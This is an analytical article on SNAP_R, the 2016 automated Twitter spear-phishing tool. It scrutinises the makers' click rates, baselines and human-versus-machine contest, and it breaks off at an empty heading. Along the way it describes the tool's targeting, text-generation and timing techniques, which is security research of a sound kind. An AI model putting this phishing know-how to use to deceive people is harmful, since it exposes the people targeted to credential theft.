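# How well did SNAP_R phish? The click rates and human-versus-machine contest reported by John Seymour and Philip Tully

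## What SNAP_R did and what its makers claimed

In August 2016 John Seymour and Philip Tully, data scientists at the security company ZeroFOX, told audiences in Las Vegas that their program had beaten a human at phishing on Twitter. The program, SNAP_R (Social Network Automated Phishing with Reconnaissance), wrote short posts addressed to particular users, put a link in each and counted the clicks. Reconnaissance here means collecting information about a target before an attack.

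ZeroFOX, a Baltimore firm, specialised in social media security, so it stood to benefit if people saw social media as dangerous. Seymour and Tully were both still working on doctorates and wrote the tool in about two months, Computerworld reported shortly before the first talk.

The contest between SNAP_R and a human became public before Seymour and Tully's conference talks. By 25 July 2016, Baltimore Tech's *Who’s Better At Phishing Twitter, Me Or Artificial Intelligence?* (2016) had reposted the opening of a Forbes article whose writer had accepted a challenge to trick more Twitter users than the software could. Black Hat (2016), a security conference, scheduled Seymour and Tully's talk for 4 August, and they repeated it on 6 August at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The DEF CON abstract, *Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering* (Tully and Seymour 2016), called SNAP_R part of “the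 world's first automated end-to-end spear phishing campaign generator for Twitter”. Seymour and Tully posted a revised account online in February 2018.

ZeroFOX also released the code. The company, which now spells its name ZeroFox, still lists SNAP_R on its public code page as a tool for "pen-testing" (penetration testing, or attacking an organisation with its permission to find weak points). According to Computerworld, Seymour and Tully built a defect into the release to hinder criminals and offered to remove it for researchers whose identity they had verified. The stated purpose was to raise awareness, and in its *Black Hat Recap 2016* (2016) the company urged people to treat links on social media as they would links in an email, and to think before clicking.

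### Phishing and its two measures

Phishing means sending deceptive messages to make people click a link, give up information or run harmful software. Mass phishing sends the same or nearly the same message to many people. Very few of them need to respond for the sender to profit. Seymour and Tully explain in their 2016 white paper, *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, that a few targets out of millions were enough for the early campaigns.

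Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person using information about them, which takes more work. Seymour spoke of “tens of minutes per target” in MIT Technology Review's *This AI Will Craft Tweets That You’ll Never Know Are Spam* (2016), while Computerworld's article gives five to ten minutes for a single email. SNAP_R was meant to remove that work by having software read the target's posts and write the message. Researchers are still pursuing the idea, with much better text generators. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a system that can write a highly tailored email from as few as ten of a person's Instagram posts, and evaluates it using the posts of 200 users.

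Two measures matter for what follows. The click rate is the share of people sent a link who clicked it; the sources also call it the click-through rate. Throughput is the number of messages sent per minute, whatever their success. Together they fix the total:

total clicks = throughput × minutes × click rate

A sender with a mediocre click rate can therefore get more clicks than a more careful one by sending faster. Computerworld's article makes this argument for SNAP_R, saying that the tool's click rate was somewhat below that of manual spear phishing but that its speed made the net return much greater.

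### How the tool worked

Seymour told The Cipher Brief, a security news site, that SNAP_R worked in two phases. It first decided whether a user was worth targeting, then wrote a tweet for that user and chose when to post it.

In the first phase, the program read public profiles and sorted users into groups using details such as job titles, follower numbers and how much they engaged with others. It was selective partly because Twitter would soon have closed an account that sent links to everybody. Seymour and Tully wanted targets who were either more likely to click or unusually valuable. A chief executive with a public job title is a valuable target but not necessarily more likely to click. Selecting active users, however, could by itself raise the click rate, apart from any effect of the messages the program wrote.

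SNAP_R began the second phase by counting the words in the target's past posts. It ignored common ones such as prepositions and took a frequent word as the topic. The tool did not work on accounts that hid their posts from the public. After choosing a topic, SNAP_R generated the text with one of two kinds of model.

A Markov model writes one word at a time and chooses each word based only on the one before it. If a user's posts contain “the” ten times and “match” follows it three times, the model will write “match” after “the” with a probability of 3/10. Because earlier words have no influence, the result often makes no sense. SNAP_R trained this model on the target's recent posts, which took seconds.

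The other model was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM is a neural network, a program whose internal numbers are adjusted by training on examples. It carries information forward from word to word, so the start of a sentence can affect its end. Seymour and Tully trained theirs over several days on more than two million tweets, along with examples of phishing and posts from the discussion site Reddit. Retraining it for every target would have been impractical, so they trained it once and started each message from the target's topic.

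The Markov model borrowed a target's vocabulary and phrasing, whereas the LSTM might take only a favourite subject from the target. In the slides for their talk, *Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering*, Seymour and Tully rated the LSTM's accuracy as high and the Markov model's as medium. They warned that the Markov model did badly with people who had posted little and could bring up topics long out of date. Their 2016 results don't include a separate click rate for either model.

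Finally, SNAP_R grouped the target's earlier posts by hour of the day and scheduled its own tweet for a random minute in the busiest hour, when the target was most likely to see it.

### Why Twitter

Early in 2016 Robbie Gallagher had presented Honey-Phish, a program that tried to phish phishers by emailing them machine-written replies with a link. It used a Markov model trained on a Reddit forum about personal finance. Only 2 phishers responded to 41 emails, about 5%, and Seymour and Tully blamed the failure on English that was noticeably unlike a human's.

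Seymour and Tully expected poor English to matter less on Twitter. The 140-character limit gave the model less room for mistakes, and readers were used to slang, abbreviations and broken grammar. Tully told MIT Technology Review that people there expect to hear from strangers and that “the culture is so permissive”. One tweet reproduced with that article shows the quality of the English: “I've been very happy with my Microsoft Surface, nice to see you there”. Each half is passable, but the two have little to do with each other.

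Shortened links also helped. Twitter users routinely shortened web addresses to save space, which hid where the links led and might have put a reader on guard in an email. Twitter also let software easily read public posts and publish new ones, and its users disclosed a great deal about themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA Researchers Present Deep Sea Phishing Exercise* also reports Tully's comment that nobody suspects their own social network of carrying harmful content.

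Most of these advantages would have helped a human phisher on Twitter just as much. Seymour and Tully credited their results both to the risks specific to social media and to their own targeting and personalisation. A click rate from Twitter alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed.

### What counted as a success

Each target received a different short link, made with Google's URL shortener goo.gl, that led to a harmless Google page. The program also began each tweet with the target's username to make it less likely that somebody else would click.

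Seymour and Tully write that they recorded the time of each click, the type of browser and the username to which the tweet had been sent. They call the links "IP-tracked", after the numerical address that identifies an internet connection. According to its documentation, Google's *urlshortener*, the interface through which software could use goo.gl, gave the number of clicks on a short link, with counts by country, browser, operating system and referrer (the page or service from which someone opened the link). It had no field for a name or an IP address. The username must have come from the design of the test, in which each link went to one person and any click on it was counted as that person's. The count showed that a person or a program had opened the link, but not that the target had.

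Since the page was harmless, nobody lost a password or picked up a virus. Seymour and Tully treated a click as a stand-in for a successful attack, but a real attacker would still have needed the visitor to type in a password or use a vulnerable device. A click is better evidence of curiosity or trust. MIT Technology Review reported that a few recipients told the sender the link was broken and asked for it again, so some of the clicks certainly came from people.

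The white paper also names a second kind of success. Instead of a link, SNAP_R could send a question from the Social Engineering Capture the Flag, a contest at DEF CON where competitors try to get specific information out of companies. Fincher and Hadnagy (2015) list that year's questions in *The DEF CON 23 Social Engineering Capture The Flag Report*. Competitors had to find out whether a company had a cafeteria, whether it had a private network for remote access, and which antivirus system it used. The answers can help an intruder pass for an insider or prepare a technical attack.

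Seymour and Tully meant to count replies to such questions as a proxy for stealing information, but they report neither the number of questions sent nor the number of answers. All the published figures for SNAP_R's success are for clicks. The missing results matter because a person who tells a stranger which antivirus system the office uses has gone much further than one who opens a link.

### The three claims

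Seymour and Tully claimed that SNAP_R's click rate was far above that of mass phishing. They reported click rates of 30% to 66% in a trial on 90 people, compared with 5% to 14% for earlier large campaigns, and described their rates as “among the highest ever reported for a large-scale phishing campaign”.

They also claimed that the rate was comparable to that of manual spear phishing, for which they cited 45%. The strength of this claim depends on which figure in their range is used. Seymour was fairly modest with reporters, telling Computerworld that the method was “slightly less effective but it's dramatically more efficient” and giving a click rate of about a third. The Register's *Hackers unleash smart Twitter phishing tool that snags two in three users* (2016) used the top of the range, which would put the program well ahead of the human experts.

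The third claim is that SNAP_R outperformed a human. It rests on the two-hour contest, in which, according to the slides, the program got 275 clicks and the person got 49. In the 2018 account, Seymour and Tully extended the claim to humans in general. Gizmodo's *Hackers Have Already Started to Weaponize Artificial Intelligence* (2017) went further in another way, reporting that the program had sent more tweets and also had a “substantially better conversion rate”, meaning click rate. A lead in total clicks could come just from sending tweets faster, so only a higher click rate would suggest that the program's tweets were more persuasive.

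## The 90-message trial and the rates it was compared with

For their first test, Seymour and Tully had SNAP_R send one tweet to each of 90 people who had used the hashtag #cat. They tested the whole tool, including its scheduling. After two hours the click rate was 17%, or about 15 people. After two days Seymour and Tully put it between 30% and 66%.

They waited two days because a scheduled tweet might not go out for hours, and its recipient might take hours more to read it. Two days was probably long enough. Over a year, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, tracked visits to fake pages imitating a large financial company and found that an average of 21 hours passed between an attack's first victim and its last.

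The very wide final range reflects two ways of counting visits, not a margin of error. The lower figure counts only the visits Seymour and Tully felt sure came from people. The higher one adds visits they thought probably did.

### Which visits came from people

Google's link reports alone could not establish the click rate. Seymour and Tully (2018) write in *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* that the reports showed visits to every link, which taken literally is a click rate of 100%. They suspected web crawlers, programs that open links automatically. Social networks, for example, crawl the links that users post to check them against lists of dangerous addresses.

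Crawlers opened many links on Twitter at the time. For *Do Bots impact Twitter activity?*, Gilani, Farahbakhsh and Crowcroft (2017) ran an account that tweeted job advertisements, and logged the visits to its links from November 2015 to January 2017. Bots made 100,194 of the 223,062 clicks, about 45%. Twitter's own crawler made 18,828 of the bot clicks, and those of Google, Yahoo and Apple together made more than 33,000. The bots' share was probably higher for SNAP_R, because each of its links had only one intended reader, while a crawler that opens every new link adds a visit however many people see the tweet.

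Seymour and Tully used two rules to separate people from crawlers. The first counted any visit with t.co as its referrer. Twitter routes the links in tweets through t.co, so they took these visits to be people clicking in Twitter's official web application. There were 27 such visits, which gives a rate of 30% for the 90 messages. The slides count clicks, so this rate also assumes that no recipient clicked twice. The second rule added visits from countries they thought crawlers were unlikely to route traffic through. This added another 36%, or about 32 recipients, and left about 31 whose links had apparently attracted only crawlers.

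The t.co rule can miss real clicks. A web browser usually sends a referrer when someone follows a link from a page, but an app may have none to send. Bursztein, Benko and colleagues (2014), in *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, looked at traffic to 100 phishing pages and found that more than 99% of the referrers were blank. They attributed this to email, because desktop mail programs supply no referrer and the big webmail services suppress it. Many human clicks can therefore arrive without a referrer, but the study doesn't show how often this happened with Twitter's apps.

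Many Twitter users were on their phones, however. In *A Simulated Cyberattack on Twitter*, Bossetta (2018) adapted SNAP_R for an experiment on people tweeting about the American midterm elections. In the larger of two samples, 138 of the 198 people posted from mobile devices. If Twitter's phone apps sometimes didn't send the referrer, 27 is an undercount.

Overcounting is less likely. A crawler could report t.co as its referrer, but only by imitating a browser. Other people had little chance to click, since Twitter showed a reply only to its sender, its addressee and any followers they shared. SNAP_R's account also followed nobody, which Seymour and Tully expected would keep other people from seeing its tweets.

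The country rule is much weaker. The country is only where the visiting computer is located, and a crawler's operator can rent computers almost anywhere. The 113 bots that Gilani and colleagues identified used 1,667 IP addresses. The ten most active bots worked from 26 networks, 25 of which were of the kind that hosts and distributes content. The type of network would therefore have been a better clue than the country, because a data centre and a home connection can be in the same country. Google's reports gave only the country.

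The rule could count a crawler in an unexpected place as a person. It could also discard a person who opened the link in an app and lived in a country with many crawlers, so 66% is not a strict upper limit. Nobody can check how often either happened, because Seymour and Tully do not name the countries.

Seymour and Tully could have measured the crawlers directly by sending similar tweets to accounts that they controlled and never opened. Any visit to those links would have come from a machine. Bossetta used Twitter's dashboard, which showed the sender how many times users had clicked the link in a tweet. It recorded 27 clicks among 138 people, or about 20%.

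The 30% is thus the figure with evidence behind it, and it may be too low. The 66% depends on a guess about geography.

### Sampling error

Suppose that exactly 27 people clicked. Ninety is still a small sample, and another 90 users of #cat would have given a somewhat different result. The Wilson interval, a standard way of estimating the uncertainty in a proportion, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

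where p is the observed share, n is the number of people and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.30 and n = 90, the centre is 30.8% and the margin 9.3 percentage points. The interval runs from 21.5% to 40.1%. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The same calculation for 59 clicks out of 90, the top of the published range, gives 55% to 75%. The two intervals do not overlap, so uncertainty about which visits were human affects the estimate more than the small sample does.

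Neither interval accounts for differences between #cat users and other people. Seymour and Tully called the trial a pilot in their slides, and it used one hashtag on one occasion. Still, 21.5% is well above 14%, the top of the range they gave for earlier mass phishing. If the earlier figures measure the same thing, chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

### "Two in three"

The press mostly emphasized the higher click rate. The Register wrote that the tool caught a victim "almost two thirds of the time" and, further down, misreported the range as 30% to 60%. Engadget's *Researcher-created Twitter bot phishes two out of three users* called the result "unbelievable" and left out the lower figure, the t.co count, by which fewer than one in three had clicked. Neither article mentioned crawlers.

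Other writers reported the click rates more carefully. Bisson (2016) put "up to 66%" above the article *How to spear-phish Twitter users with greater success* but gave the full range in the text. Mott (2016) also gave both ends of the range in *How Hackers Use A.I. to Trick You Into Clicking Sketchy Links*.

MIT Technology Review reported that roughly a third of the targets clicked. The article describes people using the hashtag #Pokemon, so this figure probably comes from a test other than the trial, perhaps the two-hour contest, although it resembles the trial's lower figure. The article also quotes Seymour's estimate of roughly 40% for handcrafted spear phishing. A day later, McGill University's *The New Spam* (2016), which directs readers to that article, gave 40% as SNAP_R's own rate.

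Journalists were not entirely to blame, because the Seymour and Tully white paper gave "between 30% and 66%" without explaining the range. The warning that unknown referrers "might be caused by bots" appeared only in the slides, and the fuller account of the two rules came out in 2018.

### Where the 5% to 14% came from

The white paper cites two sources for the success rate of earlier mass campaigns, and neither of them reports a click rate.

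One of the comparison rates comes from *Phight Phraud* (2006), a Journal of Accountancy article by Steven Thompson that advises readers on how to avoid phishing. Thompson cites the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, as saying that about 5% of recipients fall for phishing emails and give information away. The figure is second-hand, and the article names no study behind it. It also excludes people who clicked but didn't give any information.

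The other source, *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, reports a real experiment that Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz ran on users of an online auction site late in 2005. They wrote questions like those sellers receive every day, such as how soon after payment the item would ship. They sent each question through the site to their own account, then forwarded it to the target with a forged sender's address. In the version relevant here, they altered the link to look suspicious, although it still led to the real site. A target who clicked had to log in before answering. The answer went to the researchers and proved that the target had entered a working password, which the researchers never saw.

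About 11% of the targets, plus or minus three percentage points, clicked, logged in and wrote a reply within 24 hours. The 14% in the white paper is probably the top of that range. The click rate alone must have been at least 11% and may have been much higher.

Seymour and Tully kept the range of 5% to 14% in 2018 but added sources. They cited Verizon's 2017 report on data breaches, for example, for the figure that 7.3% of users were fooled by a phishing email. They also wrote that Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz had found that 7% to 11% of users would click, depending on whether the message included the user's name. But Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz concluded that including the name made little or no difference.

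This comparison favors SNAP_R, since opening a link is easier than giving up a password. The range may still be about right, because Oest and colleagues cite earlier research that put the click rate of mass phishing at 5% to 8%. A 30% click rate is roughly four to six times as high. So the first of the three claims, that SNAP_R's click rate was far above that of mass phishing, holds up numerically, even though Seymour and Tully supported it with the wrong figures.

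### Where the 45% came from

The comparison with spear phishing is much weaker. The white paper gives 45% as the rate "reported for large-scale manual spear phishing efforts" and cites a paper by Bursztein and colleagues at Google and the University of California, San Diego. In that paper, the 45% figure refers to something else.

Bursztein and colleagues took a random sample of 100 phishing pages that criminals had built with Google Forms, a tool for making online questionnaires. For each page, they divided the number of completed forms by the number of page views to get a submission rate, the share of visitors who entered their details. The rate averaged 13.7% and ranged from 3% to 45%.

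That calculation included only people who had already opened the page. Suppose that 1,000 people receive an email, 100 follow the link and 45 of those fill in the form. The submission rate is 45%, but the click rate is 10%, and only 4.5% of the recipients have given away their passwords. The 45% therefore doesn't measure how many people clicked. It was also the highest rate among 100 pages, so it would be a poor estimate of even the typical submission rate.

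The pages were also not examples of spear phishing. The mistake may come from the word "manual" in the paper's title, which refers to how criminals who had stolen a password searched the account by hand for anything worth money. Bursztein and colleagues write that such hijackers chose their victims opportunistically, and put attacks tailored to particular targets in a separate category.

Newspapers had misread the figure before Seymour and Tully did. Within a week of the study's presentation, Warner (2014) complained in *Phishing Success Rates and Google Phish* that newspapers were reporting a 45% success rate for phishing in general, and explained that the number came from the most extreme page.

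In their 2018 paper, Seymour and Tully dropped the 45% and the claim to match manual spear phishing. They instead cited the same Google study, with its average of 13.78%, among their sources for mass phishing, and didn't comment on the change. The average is still a submission rate, so it has the same fault here as the 5% and the 11%.

Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz describe an earlier experiment that measured real click rates for one kind of spear phishing. Students received an email that seemed to come from a close friend. More than 80% followed the link, and over 70% went on to enter their login details. The click rate based on the t.co count from the 90-message trial was far lower, but SNAP_R wrote to its targets as a stranger and so lacked the advantage of seeming to be a friend.

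### Twitter or the tweets?

Another weakness of the baselines is that they come mainly from email. A spam filter can remove an email before anyone sees it, but the person still counts as a recipient. A tweet that begins with a username sends that user a notification. People may also be less careful on social networks, and ZeroFox's *Black Hat 2016* (2016) refers to the "relative nonchalant security approach" of the typical social media user.

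Data from Twitter would make the best comparison. *Phishing through social bots on Twitter* (2016) describes an experiment with eight automated accounts, each of which tweeted about one subject and followed people interested in it. In the last two weeks of the four-week experiment, 437 different users did something that would have allowed an attacker to phish them, 33 of them through an organisation's network. The study's summary omits how many people saw the tweets, so a click rate cannot be calculated from it.

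The ZeroFOX article recommended a conference talk by Zinaida Benenson, who had compared email with Facebook directly. In *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth (2017) report on 1,255 people, nearly all of them students, who had signed up for what they thought was a survey of their internet habits. In January 2014 each received a message from an invented person with a link to photographs of a New Year's Eve party. Every message had the same wording and opened with "Hey!" and no name. After excluding visits by bots, Benenson and colleagues counted 194 clicks among the 975 people contacted by email (20%) and 119 among the 280 contacted on Facebook (42.5%).

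On those numbers, the click rate on Facebook was more than double the rate for email. In an earlier experiment by Benenson's group, in the summer of 2013, email had the higher rate, with 56% of recipients clicking compared with 38% on Facebook. The Facebook rate was similar in both experiments, but the email rate fell by nearly two thirds. Benenson and colleagues hypothesize that first names made the difference, since only the earlier messages used them.

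Neither experiment isolates the effect of the platform. In the later one, Benenson and colleagues did not assign people to email or Facebook at random, and they recruited the two groups at different universities. A message about a party also suits students in January better than most people at most times. So it is unclear whether moving from email to a social network raises the click rate, let alone whether moving to Twitter does.

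The high click rates are more useful for judging SNAP_R. A message that was the same for every recipient, from a sender who did not exist, had a click rate of 42.5% on Facebook, more than the 30% firmly established for SNAP_R's individually written tweets. Even by email the rate was 20%, above the 14% at the top of Seymour and Tully's range for mass phishing. A good pretext and a receptive audience can evidently lift a click rate well past 14% without any tailoring to the individual. As the 90-message trial had no control group, its 30% could be due as much to #cat users and Twitter as to what SNAP_R wrote.

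## The two-hour contest between SNAP_R and a human

In the 90-message trial, Seymour and Tully could compare SNAP_R only with figures from earlier phishing. For a direct comparison on Twitter, they ran one copy of the program for two hours while a person attempted the same task. Gizmodo identified the person as Thomas Fox-Brewster, a staff writer at Forbes.

The two-hour limit applied only to sending tweets. Seymour and Tully again waited two days before counting the clicks. They switched off SNAP_R's scheduling because it would have delayed tweets and distorted the measurement of speed.

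Fox-Brewster did a kind of mass phishing by hand, while SNAP_R wrote a separate spear-phishing tweet for each target. According to the slides by Seymour and Tully, he copied and pasted messages to different hashtags, and their 2018 paper describes "pre-built messages targeting a specific group of users".

### Two versions of the score

Seymour and Tully reported the contest results in their 2016 slides, under the title "Man vs. Machine 2 Hour Bake Off", and again in the 2018 paper with one important change. Their 2016 white paper omits the contest. The last two rows of the table are derived from the published numbers.

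| | Human, 2016 slides | Human, 2018 paper | SNAP_R, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | about 200 | 129 | 819 |
| Tweets per minute | 1.67 | 1.075 | 6.85 |
| Clicks | 49 | 49 | 275 |
| Clicks per target | 24.5% | 38.0% | 33.6% |
| Clicks per minute | 0.41 | 0.41 | 2.29 |

Fox-Brewster has 49 clicks in both the slides and the paper, but the number of people he targeted falls from about 200 to 129. Seymour and Tully do not explain the change. His tweets per minute fell in proportion, from 1.67 (200 divided by 120 minutes) to 1.075 (129 divided by 120). If the slides had counted tweets and the paper had counted people, that rate should have stayed the same.

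The lower number is probably right. It is an exact count, while the slides give a round, approximate figure. Seymour and Tully also used the lower number in their later, fuller paper, and Gizmodo had printed it in 2017, before the paper went online. A list of his messages would settle the matter, but neither the slides nor the paper includes one.

### Who had the higher click rate

Whether SNAP_R or Fox-Brewster had the higher click rate depends on which count of his targets is used. His rate is 24.5% with 200 targets, 9.1 percentage points below SNAP_R's, and 38.0% with 129 targets, 4.4 points above it. The two rates would be equal at about 146 targets.

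A two-proportion test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if both senders really had the same click rate. It starts by dividing the gap by its standard error, a measure of how much such gaps vary by chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two click rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of targets, and p is the click rate of both groups combined.

On the slides' figures, p is 324 clicks out of 1,019 targets, or 31.8%, and z is 2.47. If the senders were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about 1% of the time, so the result favours SNAP_R. But this calculation treats "about 200" as exactly 200. If the true number were 180, the probability would be about 10%, and few researchers would call the difference established.

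On the 2018 figures, p is 34.2%, z is 0.98 and the probability is about 33%, so Fox-Brewster's lead could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 13 points in his favour to about 5 points in SNAP_R's. The contest does not show that his messages were better, and it provides no evidence that SNAP_R's were.

Both calculations also assume that each target's decision was independent of the others. Fox-Brewster reused his messages, so one good or bad message could have affected many of his results at once. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the test allows for.

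### Where the lead came from

SNAP_R got 5.6 times as many clicks as Fox-Brewster. Because both had the same two hours, that ratio is the product of the ratio of their throughputs and the ratio of their click rates:

2016 slides: 4.095 × 1.371 = 5.61

2018 paper: 6.349 × 0.884 = 5.61

By the slides' figures, SNAP_R was about four times as fast as Fox-Brewster and had a somewhat higher click rate. By the paper's figures, it was more than six times as fast, but its click rate was slightly lower, so its lead in clicks came entirely from speed. If it had sent only 129 tweets, as Fox-Brewster did, it would have got about 43 clicks to his 49.

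A much simpler program than SNAP_R could have pasted Fox-Brewster's stock messages automatically, without reading anyone's past posts or generating text. At SNAP_R's pace and his 38.0% click rate, it would have got about 311 clicks, more than SNAP_R did. Twitter might have caught identical tweets sooner, and the click rate might have fallen as the program worked through less promising hashtags. Still, sending tweets quickly requires only automation. SNAP_R's language models could have helped only by raising the click rate or by helping the account avoid suspension, and the contest measured neither effect separately.

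Fox-Brewster also tweeted far too fast to be spear phishing, once every 56 seconds on the 2018 figures or every 36 seconds on the 2016 figures. Computerworld's article put the time to write one spear-phishing email at five to ten minutes. Pasting was sensible in a contest scored by total clicks, because a person writing at that speed could finish only 12 to 24 messages in two hours, and so get at most 24 clicks.

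### The claim to "outperform humans"

In the abstract of their 2018 paper, Seymour and Tully write that they "outperform humans manually performing the same task". Whether this is true depends on what "outperform" means. The phrase ends a sentence about success rates, so a reader could easily think it means that SNAP_R's tweets were more persuasive.

If winning means getting more clicks in a fixed time, SNAP_R won by 275 to 49, and uncertainty about how many people Fox-Brewster targeted does not affect that result. If it means reaching more people, SNAP_R also won, by 819 to either 129 or about 200. The body of the paper supports judging the contest by people reached. Seymour and Tully say there that they ran the second test to find out how many targets the system could reach per unit of time, and the title of their table describes its contents as throughput.

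If "outperform" means having a higher click rate, the paper's table contradicts the claim, since the human's rate was 38.0% and SNAP_R's was 33.6%. The slides' figures would support the claim, but Seymour and Tully had replaced those figures by then.

A fourth possible meaning is getting more clicks for less human effort. SNAP_R probably did so once it was running, but the contest did not measure the work done beforehand. According to the slides, the neural network took 5.5 days to train on a rented computer at 65 cents an hour, or about $86, but neither the slides nor the 2018 paper gives the time spent writing the program. That time would matter little if the program ran for a long time, but it could be large compared with a single two-hour campaign. Neither account gives the time Fox-Brewster spent writing his messages or states whether it fell within the two hours.

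The plural "humans" is harder to defend under any of these meanings, because only one reporter took part, and only once. Another person might have typed faster, chosen a hashtag with more responsive users or written a better message, and no statistical test on one competitor's clicks can measure how much people differ. As far as either account shows, the reporter was not a phishing specialist. Schneier on Security's *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports a later experiment that did use specialists, in which human experts and a fully automated system each had a 54% click rate, against 12% for a control group.

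Calling this "the same task" also overstates the similarity. The goal was clicks for both, but SNAP_R sent tailored messages and Fox-Brewster sent stock ones. Their audiences also differed, and neither account says that Seymour and Tully gave them comparable targets. SNAP_R could select active users from their profiles, whereas Fox-Brewster chose hashtags. A difference in click rate, in either direction, could therefore be due to who received the tweets.

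### What the 275 clicks may include

The slides label the totals of 275 and 49 "click-throughs", while the 2018 paper labels them "maximum click-throughs". Seymour and Tully do not define the second term, but they write that they measured clicks as in the 90-message trial, where the higher count included visits that might have come from crawlers. The contest totals probably count such visits too.

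If so, SNAP_R's 33.6% should be compared with the trial's 66%, not its 30%. That would fit another remark in the paper, that removing the scheduling "drastically reduces our clickthrough rate", since 33.6% is far below 66% but above 30%. However, the hashtag, the time and perhaps the choice of targets also changed, so the difference can't be attributed to scheduling alone.

The number of clicks that certainly came from people could be much smaller. In the trial, 27 of the 59 visits in the higher count had t.co as their referrer. If the share was the same in the contest, SNAP_R got about 126 such clicks, a rate of 15%, and Fox-Brewster got about 22, or 17% of 129 targets. These numbers are only an illustration, since Seymour and Tully published no breakdown for the contest, but they show that 33.6% is weak evidence that SNAP_R beat mass phishing again.

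Crawlers could also have affected the two competitors differently. Each SNAP_R tweet addressed one person and had its own link, but it is unclear from either account whether Fox-Brewster's tweets did the same. If he posted some openly under a hashtag, several people could have clicked the link in one tweet, and dividing his clicks by his targets would not give a true click rate.

### How far the speed can be trusted

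SNAP_R's throughput depended partly on Twitter, which limited how many requests a program could make in a given time. Seymour and Tully call this limit the largest bottleneck for their system. Reading a target's past posts used up requests, so the tool had a setting for how much of each person's history to read, which traded speed against accuracy. Seymour and Tully do not report which setting they used in the contest.

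In their slides, Seymour and Tully describe SNAP_R as "arbitrarily scalable with the number of machines". The computing does scale this way, but more machines sending tweets would probably have needed more Twitter accounts, which Twitter could shut down. When Bossetta ran his campaign based on SNAP_R in 2018, Twitter restricted the account after it sent tweets to 138 users. At the pace of the contest, SNAP_R would have reached that number in about 20 minutes. Seymour and Tully also warn in the slides that Twitter was "pretty good at flagging spam accounts", although they report no interruption during the two hours.

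Combining the best result from each test would also be a mistake. Multiplying the contest's 819 targets by the trial's 66% click rate gives about 540 clicks, but Seymour and Tully did not show that speed and click rate together in either test. SNAP_R achieved the higher click rate with scheduling, which it did not use in the faster contest.

### How others retold the contest

Of the retellings, Gizmodo's article most clearly conflicts with its own numbers. It credits SNAP_R with a much better conversion rate, but reports 275 victims among "over 800 users" for the program and 49 among 129 for Fox-Brewster. SNAP_R's rate was therefore no more than about 34%, compared with his 38%. The mistake probably came from confusing more total clicks with a higher conversion rate. The article also gives SNAP_R's pace as 6.75 tweets a minute instead of 6.85, which doesn't affect the result.

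It is unclear whether the #Pokemon test that MIT Technology Review described was the contest. Its date, July 2016, and its click rate of about a third would fit, but the article mentions no human competitor, and Seymour and Tully do not name the contest's hashtags. When another website republished the article, its editor mentioned the Forbes competition separately, summing it up as "the AI wins".

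Other headlines emphasized the writing instead of the speed. The Atlantic's 2016 headline, *The Twitter Bot That Sounds Just Like You*, was about imitation, the part of SNAP_R's performance for which the contest provides the least evidence.

Seymour and Tully gave the public different click rates. In a 2018 SearchSecurity interview at a security conference, Tully said that the method could get "30% to 35% click-through rates". That range covers the trial's lower figure and the contest's 33.6%, but he mentioned neither the 66% nor the human competitor. Seymour, in a later summary, wrote that machine learning could raise click rates "possibly up to as high as 66%", about twice Tully's figures.

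Academic writers have cited SNAP_R mainly as an example of what was possible. In *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (2019), King, Aggarwal and colleagues use it as one of two experiments showing that AI could help people commit crimes, and stress that the program tailored messages while producing them in bulk. Their argument rests on the program having worked, so it does not depend on who won the contest. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) likewise presents SNAP_R as a way to automate the slow work of spear phishing, but dates its creation to 2018, two years after Seymour and Tully showed it in Las Vegas.

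## What the tests left uncontrolled and what later experiments found

Neither of Seymour and Tully's tests measured how often similar people click when they get a different message, which they would have needed to know to credit the clicks to SNAP_R's writing. No group received generic tweets, messages were not assigned at random, and the results do not separate the Markov model from the neural network. Every target got the complete attack, so the text is only one of several possible reasons for a click.

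### What else could have raised the click rate

SNAP_R chose its targets before it wrote to them. In 2018 Seymour and Tully explained that an algorithm sorted users into three groups and that they kept the one they had "empirically identified as likely to lead to a successful phish". Its members tended to have many followers and posts, old accounts, detailed biographies and customised settings. The paper gives no click rates for the other two groups. It reports a silhouette score of 0.71 (the maximum is 1), which measures how distinct the groups are, not how often their members click. If the selection worked as intended, it would have raised the click rate of any tweet sent to the chosen users.

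The account, the links and the choice of targets may also have raised the click rate. Seymour and Tully gave the account an embellished profile and had it interact normally with other users to make it more believable. They chose goo.gl for the links partly because people trusted Google's name. People who post under a hashtag like #cat are active on Twitter and perhaps pleased to hear from a stranger with the same interest. A tweet that said only "Look at this cat" and gave a link would have had all these advantages.

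### The scheduling effect

Seymour and Tully comment on the effect of only one of these features, timing. If they are right that the click rate fell sharply without scheduling, much of SNAP_R's success came from posting when the target was likely to be on Twitter, and a generic tweet posted at the same moment would also have drawn more clicks.

The paper does not describe a test of scheduling alone, so the remark probably comes from comparing the 90-message trial with the two-hour contest. The contest's 33.6% click rate falls within the trial's range, so it is unclear whether the rate rose or fell.

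SNAP_R also sent nine times as many tweets in the contest as in the trial, so it may have targeted less promising users, or Twitter may have hidden some of its tweets as spam. Either would have lowered the click rate regardless of scheduling. But a scheduled tweet in the trial could be held for most of a day before going out. If the two-day wait began when SNAP_R wrote the tweet, the trial's tweets had less time to collect clicks, and the comparison understates the benefit of scheduling.

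Seymour and Tully could easily have tested the effect of timing directly by writing tweets for 90 people and tossing a coin for each one to decide whether to post it at once or in the target's busiest hour. If the true click rates were 66% and 34%, about 38 people in each group would have been enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold.

### "Controlled experiments"

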